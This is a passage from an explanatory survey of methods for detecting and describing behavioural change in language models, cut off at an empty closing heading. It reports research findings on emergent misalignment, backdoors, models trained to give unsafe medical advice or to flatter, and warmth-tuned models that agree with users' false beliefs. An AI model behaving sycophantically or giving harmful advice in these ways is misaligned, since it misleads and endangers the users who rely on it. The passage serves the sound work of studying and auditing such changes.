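Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose one model answers "Yes it can" and "Yes it should", and another answers "Sure it can" and "Sure it should". Each model's two answers match in two positions, and answers from different models match in 1.5 on average, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

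This kernel is very sensitive to style, but it can't distinguish style from stance. If the second model had begun its answers with "No" instead of "Sure", the MMD would still be 1. The kernel also compares words by position, so "Well yes it can" doesn't match "Yes it can" anywhere, because the extra word shifts the rest. A new habit of opening with a greeting could look like a completely different way of answering.

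In simulations, the researchers had models continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts for up to 50 tokens each. They tried to detect watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical signal to the text, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. With ten continuations per extract, the test had a median power of 77.4%, but its power was much lower against the mildest form of quantisation.

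The test also detected light fine-tuning. After one pass through 1,000 examples, it distinguished the tuned Llama-3 8B from the original more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia extracts. Fine-tuning on one subject had changed how the model wrote about others, but the MMD doesn't measure whether a reader would notice the change.

Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints (model services offered through an API) that were advertised as serving Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, so MMD can measure the size of a difference as well as detect it.

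### Comparing one feature at a time

Researchers can find out which aspects of style have changed by testing separate features of the text. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured each text's length, use of long words, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading and sentiment. They also used psycholinguistic scores, which count words that psychologists associate with qualities such as confidence or analytical thinking.

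For each feature, they compared the two models with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = the largest value, over all x, of |share of P's texts scoring x or less − share of Q's texts scoring x or less|

If 40% of one model's reviews and 25% of another's have 100 words or fewer, the gap at that length is 15 percentage points, so D is at least 0.15. Like the betting test, D compares whole distributions instead of averages.

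Dima and colleagues compared five older OpenAI models, with 8,800 texts in each set. Word count, long words and sentiment separated the models clearly. The share of common verbs and a score for the writer's apparent social status were less reliable. The simplest features were among the most sensitive. They are useful for detecting a change but less useful for interpreting it, since a change in length has many possible causes.

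Testing many features also creates more chances of a false alarm. With ten independent features, each tested at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.5%. Fisher's method instead combines the p-values, the probabilities of results at least as extreme if the models were the same, by adding their logarithms:

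Ψ = −2 × Σ ln p

Combining tests lets several weak signals add up to a strong one, but it assumes that the tests are independent. Dima and colleagues combined word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary, which they call arguably independent. Their independence is doubtful, because measures of vocabulary tend to depend on a text's length.

### Comparing an agent's choice of tools

Language models increasingly work as agents, which use tools such as calendars and email services to carry out tasks. Some systems hide the model's text and show only which tool it used. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore test which tool a model chooses when several would do the same job. For example, a situation might offer Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending a message. They asked each model 50 times in each of 20 situations, and shuffled the order of the tools so that a preference for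 the first option wouldn't affect the result.

This is also an MMD test, with a kernel that equals 1 if two choices in the same situation are identical and 0 otherwise. The test distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 models and never found a difference between two samples from the same model. It worked equally well in a smaller experiment that replaced the tools' names with random ones.

The main advantage appeared when the researchers changed only the system prompt. They tested five models with three system prompts each, comparing every case with the same model running without a system prompt. The text-based MMD test reported a difference in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and the tool test reported a difference in one. For three models, the text-based test reported a difference even when the system prompt was a single space.

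Wang and colleagues call these results false positives because the weights were the same. That label is correct if identity means provenance, but the system prompts may have changed how the models wrote, and a researcher studying style would want to detect that.

Choices of tool have no tone, so this test can't detect a change of style directly, but it can help show how far a change extends. Wang and colleagues included three Hermes models, made by applying the same chat-persona fine-tuning to three different models. Each Hermes model's tool choices were closer to those of the model it came from than to those of the other Hermes models, so the shared training had evidently not given them a shared pattern of choices. The test could still distinguish each one from its original. Training a Qwen3 model to reason had a much larger effect, leaving it about 14 times as far from the other Qwen3 models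 as they were from each other.

### Small and mixed changes

All of these tests lose power when a change is small or affects only some answers. With five answers per situation instead of 50, the tool test distinguished only about 66% of the 630 pairs. More data would help, but the amount needed can rise quickly.

Suppose a provider uses an altered model for a fifth of its answers and the original for the rest. The average features of the mixture then move a fifth of the way towards those of the altered model. MMD is a squared distance, so it falls to 0.2² = 4% of its full value. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that at about this proportion, the test detected quantised versions of large models hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm. For smaller models, its power was below 20% even when every answer came from the quantised version.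 This is much lower than Gao and colleagues' median, which suggests that power measured on one set of models and changes does not reliably predict power on another.

Better features alone can't overcome one limit of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With 22,000 texts in each set, the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions must be at least about 1.3 percentage points to be significant at 5%. Replacing 1% of the texts can't open a gap of more than one point, however unusual the new texts are. Consistent with this limit, Dima and colleagues found that no feature detected a 1% replacement, while word count detected a 2% replacement in 84% of comparisons.

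Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. If fine-tuning changes a model's answers to one prompt in a thousand, a random set of 500 prompts has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. Richter and colleagues say their test isn't designed to find such isolated changes, such as backdoors, which produce harmful responses only after a particular trigger.

### What a detected difference means

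A significant result means that the models differ on a particular score, for a particular set of prompts. Richter and colleagues found that random errors in the scores delayed detection without preventing it. A consistent bias is harmless if it affects both models equally and the network can learn to correct for it. The greater danger is a score that responds to something other than the trait it is meant to measure, such as a warmth score that rises with length. The test could then detect a real change in the score even if the model were no warmer.

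An experiment by Dima and colleagues shows how hard it can be to interpret a reliable result. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with an ordinary system prompt. They then added a line telling the model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" or, in another version, the brightest and happiest. The test easily detected both additions. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment fell from 0.584 to 0.420 with the sad line, but it also fell, to 0.480, with the happy one.

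The test and its very small p-values don't explain why a cheerful instruction made the reviews more negative. The model may have reacted to being told to ignore the line, or invented darker books. The sentiment score counts emotional words, so an enthusiastic review of a frightening novel can score low. To choose between these explanations, the researchers would have to read the reviews or vary the instruction.

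The software that runs the model can also cause differences, as the choice of server did in Kaplan's study. Cai and colleagues note that running copies of the same model on different software can produce a large MMD between them.

Critics could say that this view hides a theory of identity in its choice of score, prompts and tolerance. Its supporters can accept that these choices need a reason, but maintain that once researchers have made them, anyone can check whether the chosen quantity changed. This seems right for claims of change, but behavioural identity is a claim that something stayed the same. If tests find a change in tone but not in stance, the stance may still have changed by an amount that the test had too little power to detect. Adding a tolerance doesn't solve this, because the null hypothesis is still that the change is within it. To show that stance persisted, researchers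 would need to make the null hypothesis that the change is larger than the tolerance, and collect enough data to reject it.

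## Recognising a model from its text and describing what changed

A statistical test can show that two sets of answers differ, but not which model wrote a particular answer or what makes its writing distinctive. Researchers train classifiers to recognise the author, and use other methods to describe the difference. A successful classifier may have learned only which words the model uses most, so its success isn't enough to show that the model has a lasting identity.

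### Training a classifier to recognise a model

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, using 10,000 to train a classifier and 1,000 to test it. The classifier is a language model that converts the first 512 tokens of an answer into a list of numbers. A final layer converts that list into five scores, one for each model, and the classifier picks the model with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to raise the score of the model that produced the answer.

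The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% for guessing. It had done more than memorise subjects, since in a similar experiment with four smaller open models, classifiers trained on answers to one collection of prompts were 88% to 99% accurate on answers to other collections. Sampling methods were much harder to identify. Classifiers trained to tell which of two methods had produced an answer from Llama were never more than 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

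Newer models are also easy to recognise. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) tested how well models can be identified from political analyses they wrote in assigned roles. An F1 score is 1 if a classifier finds all of a model's texts and never attributes another model's text to it. On new texts, the scores were 1.000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.996 for GPT-5.2 and 0.945 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

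### What shuffling and rewriting reveal

To find out which features of the text identify a model, Sun and colleagues altered the five chat models' answers in different ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Original answers** | 97.1% |
| **Words only, without punctuation or formatting** | 95.1% |
| **The same words in random order** | 88.9% |
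| **The same letters in random order** | 39.1% |
| **Formatting only, with the text blanked out** | 73.1% |
| **Paraphrases** | 91.4% |
| **Chinese translations** | 91.8% |
| **One-paragraph summaries** | 58.1% |

The result for shuffled words means that word frequencies alone are enough to tell which model wrote most answers. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other models, while ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as". Shuffling also removes much of the evidence of an answer's stance. "Lend it, don't wait" and "Don't lend it, wait" contain the same four words, so a classifier given shuffled text can't tell them apart.

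Paraphrasing and translation change the words, so something else must explain why accuracy stays high. Sun and colleagues attribute it to meaning, which is partly right, but meaning here includes how much detail a model gives, which points it makes and how it orders them. A long answer with five examples keeps its length and its examples when translated into Chinese. Summaries remove much of this, and accuracy falls to 58.1%, still almost three times the rate for guessing. The models therefore seem to differ somewhat in which points they mention, though not necessarily in what they recommend.

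Because a new classifier is trained for each version, the results also don't show whether the same clues to the author survive rewriting. One classifier might recognise ChatGPT by the word "certainly" in the original answers, and another by the number of examples in the paraphrases. To test whether the original clues survive, researchers would have to train a classifier on the original answers and apply it unchanged to the rewritten ones.

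*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports much larger losses with seven models. A classifier based on word frequencies was 98.7% accurate on the original passages and 96.7% accurate after translation into another language and back. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a rewrite in a different style, compared with 14% for guessing. Such losses would be expected if the classifier had learned only from the originals, although the two studies also used different models and texts.

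Researchers also need to check that a paraphrase has kept the original meaning. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) flags paraphrases that are less than half or more than one and a half times as long as the original, or whose numerical representation is too far from the original's. For a sample of paraphrases, it also uses a model to test whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other. This last check matters for stance, because "lend it" and "don't lend it" can have similar numerical representations.

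*Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that identifies models from one-word answers rather than prose, by counting how often each model gives each answer. When most models answer "lavender", for example, one might repeatedly answer "petrichor". Of 96 commercial endpoints, 92 matched the model they were advertised as serving. Like Wang and colleagues' test of tool choices, the method reveals little about a model's manner.

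### Models that share a base

Sun and colleagues also tested closely related models, which helps to show whether the signature comes from pre-training or fine-tuning.

| Models compared | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| **Four sizes of Qwen2.5, all instruction-tuned** | 59.8% | 25% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction tuning** | 96.8% | 50% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on Llama's answers, and on Gemma's** | 98.9% | 50% |
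| **Llama and Gemma base models, both fine-tuned on ChatGPT's dialogues** | 59.8% | 50% |

Two copies of the same base model became almost perfectly distinguishable after they were fine-tuned to imitate different models. When two different base models were fine-tuned on the same dialogues, the classifier's accuracy in distinguishing them fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. In these experiments, the signature came mostly from the fine-tuning data. The classifier's 96.8% accuracy in distinguishing Qwen's text before and after tuning is harder to interpret. Elsewhere in the study, base models continued web pages while tuned models answered chat prompts. If that was also true here, the classifier could have relied on subject matter.

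By contrast, Wang and colleagues' Hermes models made tool choices similar to those of the models they came from, despite their shared persona training. The comparison is tentative because the two studies used different models and training, but it suggests that fine-tuning can replace a model's writing style while leaving many of its choices unchanged.

Even light fine-tuning can make a model recognisable from its text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) distinguished versions of one base model adapted with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. Accuracy fell as they altered the text's wording and surface features, but much of the signal remained.

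### From a signature to an identity

A classifier that relies on word frequencies might still recognise a model after fine-tuning has made it warmer, even if the model now gives different advice. If we conclude from this that the model has kept its behavioural identity, then that identity includes its word habits but not its advice.

Different models can also share a signature. A Qwen model trained to imitate Llama may write so much like it that a classifier confuses the two, although they have different weights and may have different abilities. A company could also remove a model's signature by requiring a plain house style, without changing any of the model's advice.

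Most classifiers must also choose from a fixed list of models. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and showed the classifier Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. A classifier could similarly give a fine-tuned model its old name because the other names on the list fit even less well.

A fairer test would use a classifier trained before the fine-tuning, with a "none of these" option. Researchers could give it pairs of texts with the same advice in different words, and pairs with opposite advice in nearly the same words. If its outputs changed with the wording but not the advice, it would have learned to recognise a style. Researchers would then need a separate measure of stance to tell whether the advice had changed.

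### Describing differences with VibeCheck

A classifier's accuracy doesn't tell a reader how two models differ. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, introduced a method that finds differences people can understand, which they call vibes. Each vibe is an axis with a low and a high end, such as formal to friendly. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' answers, and proposes axes on which the answers differ.
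2. Two LLM judges decide which answer in each pair is higher on each axis. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and its verdict counts as a tie if it changes with the order.
3. The researchers discard axes on which the judges rarely agree or the models hardly differ.
4. A simple statistical model uses the remaining scores to predict which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o then looks for new axes in the pairs that it got wrong.

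The researchers measure agreement between the judges with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4. The researchers require at least 0.2. To measure how far the models differ, they score each pair 1 if the first model is higher on the trait, −1 if the second is higher and 0 for a tie, then take the average. If the first model is friendlier in 45 of 100 pairs and the second in 25, the average is 0.2. The average must be at least 0.05 or at most −0.05.

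Dunlap and colleagues applied the method to conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Llama-3-70B was friendlier and funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. On new conversations, the scores identified the right model about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a list of ten axes prepared in advance and 50% for guessing.

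Testing on new conversations guards against a set of axes that fits only the original examples, but it doesn't validate each axis separately. The cut-off of 0.05 protects only weakly against chance. With 400 pairs, no ties and no real difference between the models, about a third of axes would pass it. Dunlap and colleagues warn that running the method again can produce different axes.

High accuracy can come from trivial differences. On mathematics problems, VibeCheck distinguished GPT-4o from Llama-405B 97% of the time, and one of the clearest differences was that Llama labelled its steps with headings. To learn whether a model's character has changed, a researcher would have to look at what the axes describe, not only at how well they predict which model wrote a text.

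### Testing hypotheses on new prompts

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, test each description separately. They compare a model before and after a change as follows:

1. Sort the prompts into groups with related content, and have both models answer them.
2. Divide each group's prompts into one set for proposing hypotheses and another for testing them.
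3. Have GPT-5 read about 20 answers from each model in the first set and describe how the models differ.
4. Show a second language model this hypothesis with an answer from the other set, without revealing who wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
5. Test whether the original model's answers receive higher ratings than the changed model's.

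The AUC of a hypothesis measures its strength. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the original model gets a higher rating than one from the changed model. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless hypothesis and 1 for a perfect one.

Testing 135 hypotheses at the 5% level would produce about seven false positives if none were true. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted hypotheses below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with a limit of 0.05 × i ÷ the number of tests. It then accepts every hypothesis up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. With p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three pass. The Bonferroni correction would apply the limit of 0.0125 to all four and accept only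 the first.

In one of their case studies, the researchers edited ten facts in Llama 3, including one whose answer they changed to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Ordinary yes-or-no questions about the model's persona showed almost no change. But in longer answers, the edited model often drifted to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It also endorsed dominance and justified harm more often. A baseline profile with only yes-or-no questions would not have shown these changes.

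Another model had been trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses from prompts about persona passed, but about 10 of 50 did on prompts that asked the model to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Its answers to those prompts were vaguer and less accurate. The persona result doesn't rule out small changes, because with 400 ratings per hypothesis, a single true hypothesis among the 135 would have needed an AUC of about 0.60 to pass.

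A hypothesis can also pass without being entirely true. If GPT-5 wrote that the changed model was warmer and more cautious, a difference in warmth alone could raise the AUC. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that hypotheses tend to combine several differences in tone, style, stance and content. Their instructions to GPT-5 also put content before style, so a report that doesn't mention tone is weak evidence that tone stayed the same.

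Researchers can also generate descriptions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method based on language models performed about as well as the autoencoder method and usually described differences more abstractly.

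### Traces in activation differences

The effects of fine-tuning can be visible inside a model even when it processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in activations in the middle layer:

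δ = average of (h after − h before)

Unlike a persona vector, δ doesn't require researchers to choose a trait in advance. Minder and colleagues interpreted δ by inserting it into a short prompt and recording the tokens the model then gave the highest probability, and by using it to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Its most likely tokens included "cat" and "kitty", and when they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista, it wrote about "cat coffee".

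The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to the models before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without these results succeeded in only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

They think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by making text about baking more likely in every context. When they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

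Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one unrelated sample for every ten training samples. When the two amounts were equal, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. Broad chat training left few or no traces.

Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained test models may be poor substitutes for models with more varied training. Much of the evidence for the view that fine-tuning changes a character comes from narrow training on insecure code or bad medical advice. A method that detects those changes might miss the effects of a varied dataset designed to make a model warmer. However, such a dataset could cover many subjects in the same tone, and it is unclear whether a shared tone would leave a trace like that of narrow training.

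Later methods are meant to handle more complex changes. *Diff Mining* (2026), which also uses unrelated text, compares the scores two models give every possible next token and groups the differences so that distinct effects of training can appear separately. Other researchers have a model describe activation differences in ordinary language. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such descriptions are trustworthy only if the mapping from activations to language is compositional, which roughly means that combining activations should combine the meanings of their descriptions.

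### Explaining the change itself

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that researchers should explain the change in behaviour, not just each model's behaviour separately. They define a behavioural shift as a change in a chosen measure that exceeds a set threshold, and propose ten standards for explaining one. Among other things, researchers should compare both models under the same conditions, check that the explanation holds across paraphrases and repeated training, and separate the effect of the training from general drift. They should also test causes by intervening on the model, and state which claims are only correlations.

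The main example is a small Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the original model recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time. Training on harmful advice significantly lowered that rate, while training on correct advice did not significantly change it. The estimated fall exceeded the 10-percentage-point threshold for a shift, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 8.6 to 29.0 points. The evidence that the rate fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fell by more than the threshold.

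One prompt shows why explaining what fine-tuning changed requires both models. The researchers calculated how much each word in the prompt contributed to the fine-tuned model's answer, and "headache" contributed the most. When they subtracted the original model's values, "mild" had the largest increase, which suggests that the training had made the model more responsive to words that play down symptoms.

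The researchers then compared the two models' activations layer by layer and found the largest difference in the third-to-last layer. When they repeated the comparison with paraphrased prompts and with three separate training runs, the pattern across layers was almost identical each time, with correlations of 0.99. These correlations alone don't link the pattern to the harmful advice, because they would also be high if fine-tuning of any kind mainly changed the last few layers.

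To test for a causal link, Ciaperoni and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations in that layer with the original model's. This raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 points, but the same replacement in an early layer had no significant effect. This is partly to be expected, because a layer so close to the output largely determines the next token, so replacing its activations comes close to letting the original model write the answer. A more demanding test would replace only the part of the activations that distinguishes the harmful model from the one trained on correct advice.

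## Does a change of tone bring a change of stance?

Training a model on harmful medical advice predictably makes its own advice worse. The effect of training data that change only the tone is less obvious. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier usually wants the advice to stay the same, and the four views disagree about whether it will.

On the thin-layer view, a friendlier model should give the same advice in kinder words. On the character view, it might agree with its users more, because warm people often avoid contradicting others. If a model's profile depends on how researchers ask, its advice should change only for some kinds of question. Researchers who test for change without a theory of identity make no prediction.

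### Training five models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 responses from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They sampled equally from six kinds of request, and they included refusals so that the training wouldn't teach the models to stop refusing. GPT-4o then rewrote every response to sound warmer, with instructions to keep its exact meaning, content and factual accuracy. The intended changes included expressions of empathy, informal wording and validating language.

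They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. To check that the models had become warmer, they used a score that an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), explains in more detail. A small language model, GPT-2, calculates how probable a text is after a phrase such as "The friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said":

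warmth = ln P(text after "friend") − ln P(text after "stranger")

The score rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after the second pass. Human raters also found these models warmer than the originals.

The tests used questions with verifiable answers. GPT-4o marked the responses, and the researchers checked its marking against people's.

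| Test | Increase in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Medical questions (MedQA)** | 8.6 |
| **Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA)** | 8.4 |
| **Conspiracy theories and disinformation (Disinfo)** | 5.4 |
| **General knowledge (TriviaQA)** | 4.9 |

The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points. This is more than any average in the table, so it presumably describes particular models and harder versions of the questions.

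For those harder versions, the researchers added a personal remark, a mistaken belief, or both. In the paper's example, a user who feels down thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Admiration or deference towards the model** | 5.2 |
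| **Nothing** | 7.4 |
| **A false belief** | 11 |
| **Sadness** | 11.9 |
| **A false belief and an emotion** | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between them mean little. But the effect of warmth training clearly depended on the question, as predicted by the view that a model's profile depends on the questions asked. Sycophancy doesn't fully explain the effect, because about two thirds of the extra errors that warm models made when users stated a false belief also appeared when users stated no belief.

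### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and on school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. So the warm models probably kept most of their knowledge but used it less reliably when answering freely.

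Length explains little of the effect. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and the originals 877. Error rates were 0.32 points lower for each extra 100 characters, so the 143-character difference would account for about half a point. After the researchers adjusted for length, the effect was still 6.99 points.

In the most informative control, the researchers had the same responses rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. Across conditions, the error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of conditions. The earlier version of the study included only two cold models, so the later one tests this explanation more widely.

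The cold models rule out the conversations themselves, and fine-tuning in itself, as the cause. The match is less exact for GPT-4o because the researchers had to train its cold version with a lower learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments to the weights. The researchers also acknowledge that warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth.

Asking the original models to be warm in a system prompt, without any fine-tuning, also raised errors, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b when users stated a false belief. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. This suggests that the models already associated warmth with agreeing, which fits the character view better than the thin-layer view.

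Another possible explanation is that some of the change in stance was already in the training data. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten responses with the originals. If 6% of all the rewrites had altered the content, a random sample of 50 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Validating language is also hard to add without changing what an answer asserts. For example, "You're right to be worried" is warm, but it also means that the worry is justified.

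Researchers also disagree about whether warmth training makes models less safe. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training does make models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. To test whether the cause is empathy itself or the way researchers build the training data, they rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. The model then trains on warm replies from conversations where the assistant has to stand firm. If training on this data doesn't make models easier to manipulate, warmth alone can't be the cause.

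### Conversational style from 100 examples

Marquardt and Brule (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*. They work at the company Restack and wanted a voice assistant whose answers sounded natural when read aloud. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers from Wikipedia articles, then rephrase each answer conversationally while keeping its content. In one answer about a swimming pool, the formal "was shut down in 1967" became "Well, the pool closed down in 1967".

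They measured the style with the Flesch reading-ease score:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Training answers had to score at least 75, and a model's answer counted as conversational if it scored at least 60. After training on only 100 examples, most versions of a 1-billion-weight Llama model gave conversational answers more than 90% of the time. Without this training, the model usually did not, even when the system prompt asked for a conversational tone.

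To check whether fine-tuning had preserved the content, Marquardt and Brule compared the model's answers with the expected ones. They used an encoder model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Similarity rose after every kind of fine-tuning, so they concluded that the quality of the content hadn't fallen.

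This doesn't contradict the warmth study, because reading ease measures word and sentence length, not warmth. An insult in short words would also score as conversational. Reading ease doesn't measure stance either. "You should lend him the money" and "You should not lend him the money" give opposite advice but score about 102 and 103. The questions were also factual and included no user opinions or feelings, so pleasing the user never conflicted with answering correctly.

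### Why semantic similarity can miss a change of stance

Two answers that give opposite advice usually share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings can be very similar. A simplified embedding might have three numbers, one each for subject, tone and advice. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear labels.

| Answer | Embedding | Similarity to the expected answer |
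|---|---|---|
| **Expected answer** | (6, 1, 1) | 1 |
| **Same advice, different tone** | (6, −2, 1) | 0.89 |
| **Opposite advice, same tone** | (6, 1, −1) | 0.95 |

The answer with the wrong advice scores as closer to the expected answer than the one with the right advice, because the score depends mostly on the subject and the wrong answer happens to match the expected tone.

Marquardt and Brule's expected answers were conversational, so a model that learned only that style would have moved closer to them, and the gain could have hidden a loss of accuracy. Averaging makes such a loss even harder to see. If fine-tuning reversed the answers to 7 questions in 100, about the rate at which warmth training added errors, and each reversal lowered the similarity by 0.05, the average would fall by only 0.0035.

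Their result is good evidence that a few examples can change a model's style, but weak evidence that its stance stayed the same. Marking each answer as right or wrong, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, would have tested its stance directly.

### Emergent misalignment and how far it spreads

In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code, and the models became misaligned on unrelated tasks. Harmful conduct spread from one subject to others, but code has little tone, so this isn't an example of tone changing stance. The result does make it more plausible that training on one thing could alter a model's opinions about another.

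Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether it is possible to predict how a trained behaviour spreads to other subjects. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked about law or medicine. An LLM judge then measured how often each model behaved the same way on other subjects, such as cooking or home repairs. The researchers varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings to get models that had learned the behaviour to different degrees.

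The rates on the two subjects followed an approximately straight line after a conversion called the probit:

z(other subject) = α + β × z(training subject)

Here z converts a percentage to a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The slope, β, measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it.

For all 14 main pairs of subjects, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation among models and settings. As a harder test, the researchers also fitted the line without one of the models and used it to predict that model's results. The median R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 from sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The shared line could therefore be quite wrong about a particular model.

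Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing the slope, so they reduced the spread mainly by teaching the behaviour less well. Training different layers did change the slope for unsafe advice. For medical advice spreading to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 after training only the first three layers and 0.37 after training only the last three. The table applies these slopes with an invented α of −0.5 for both.

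| Unsafe answers on medicine | On home repairs, first layers trained | On home repairs, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| **16%** | 13% | 19% |
| **50%** | 31% | 31% |
| **84%** | 55% | 45% |
| **98%** | 78% | 59% |

Training the last layers limits the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well, as Mukherjee and colleagues also report. It is unclear why the layer matters. Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, but the slope under steering showed no consistent trend with depth. The layer where a vector best elicits a trait therefore doesn't explain how far training spreads it.

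Flattery, by contrast, was about as common on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained. If warmth training teaches a model to agree with users in some conversations, the model may well do the same in others.

An earlier paper, *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), tested LoRA at different ranks, which set the number of added weights, and found that misalignment peaked at a middle rank of about 50. Mukherjee and colleagues found that rank barely changed the slope. Both findings can be true if rank affects how strongly a model learns a behaviour but not how the behaviour spreads, which may help explain the earlier peak. However, the two studies used different training data.

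Mukherjee and colleagues measured one behaviour across subjects, so their line doesn't connect tone with stance. Researchers could use the same method to test for a connection by plotting how often each saved version of a model endorses false beliefs against its warmth. A flat line would mean that the model could become warmer without endorsing more false beliefs.

### Side effects of training a character

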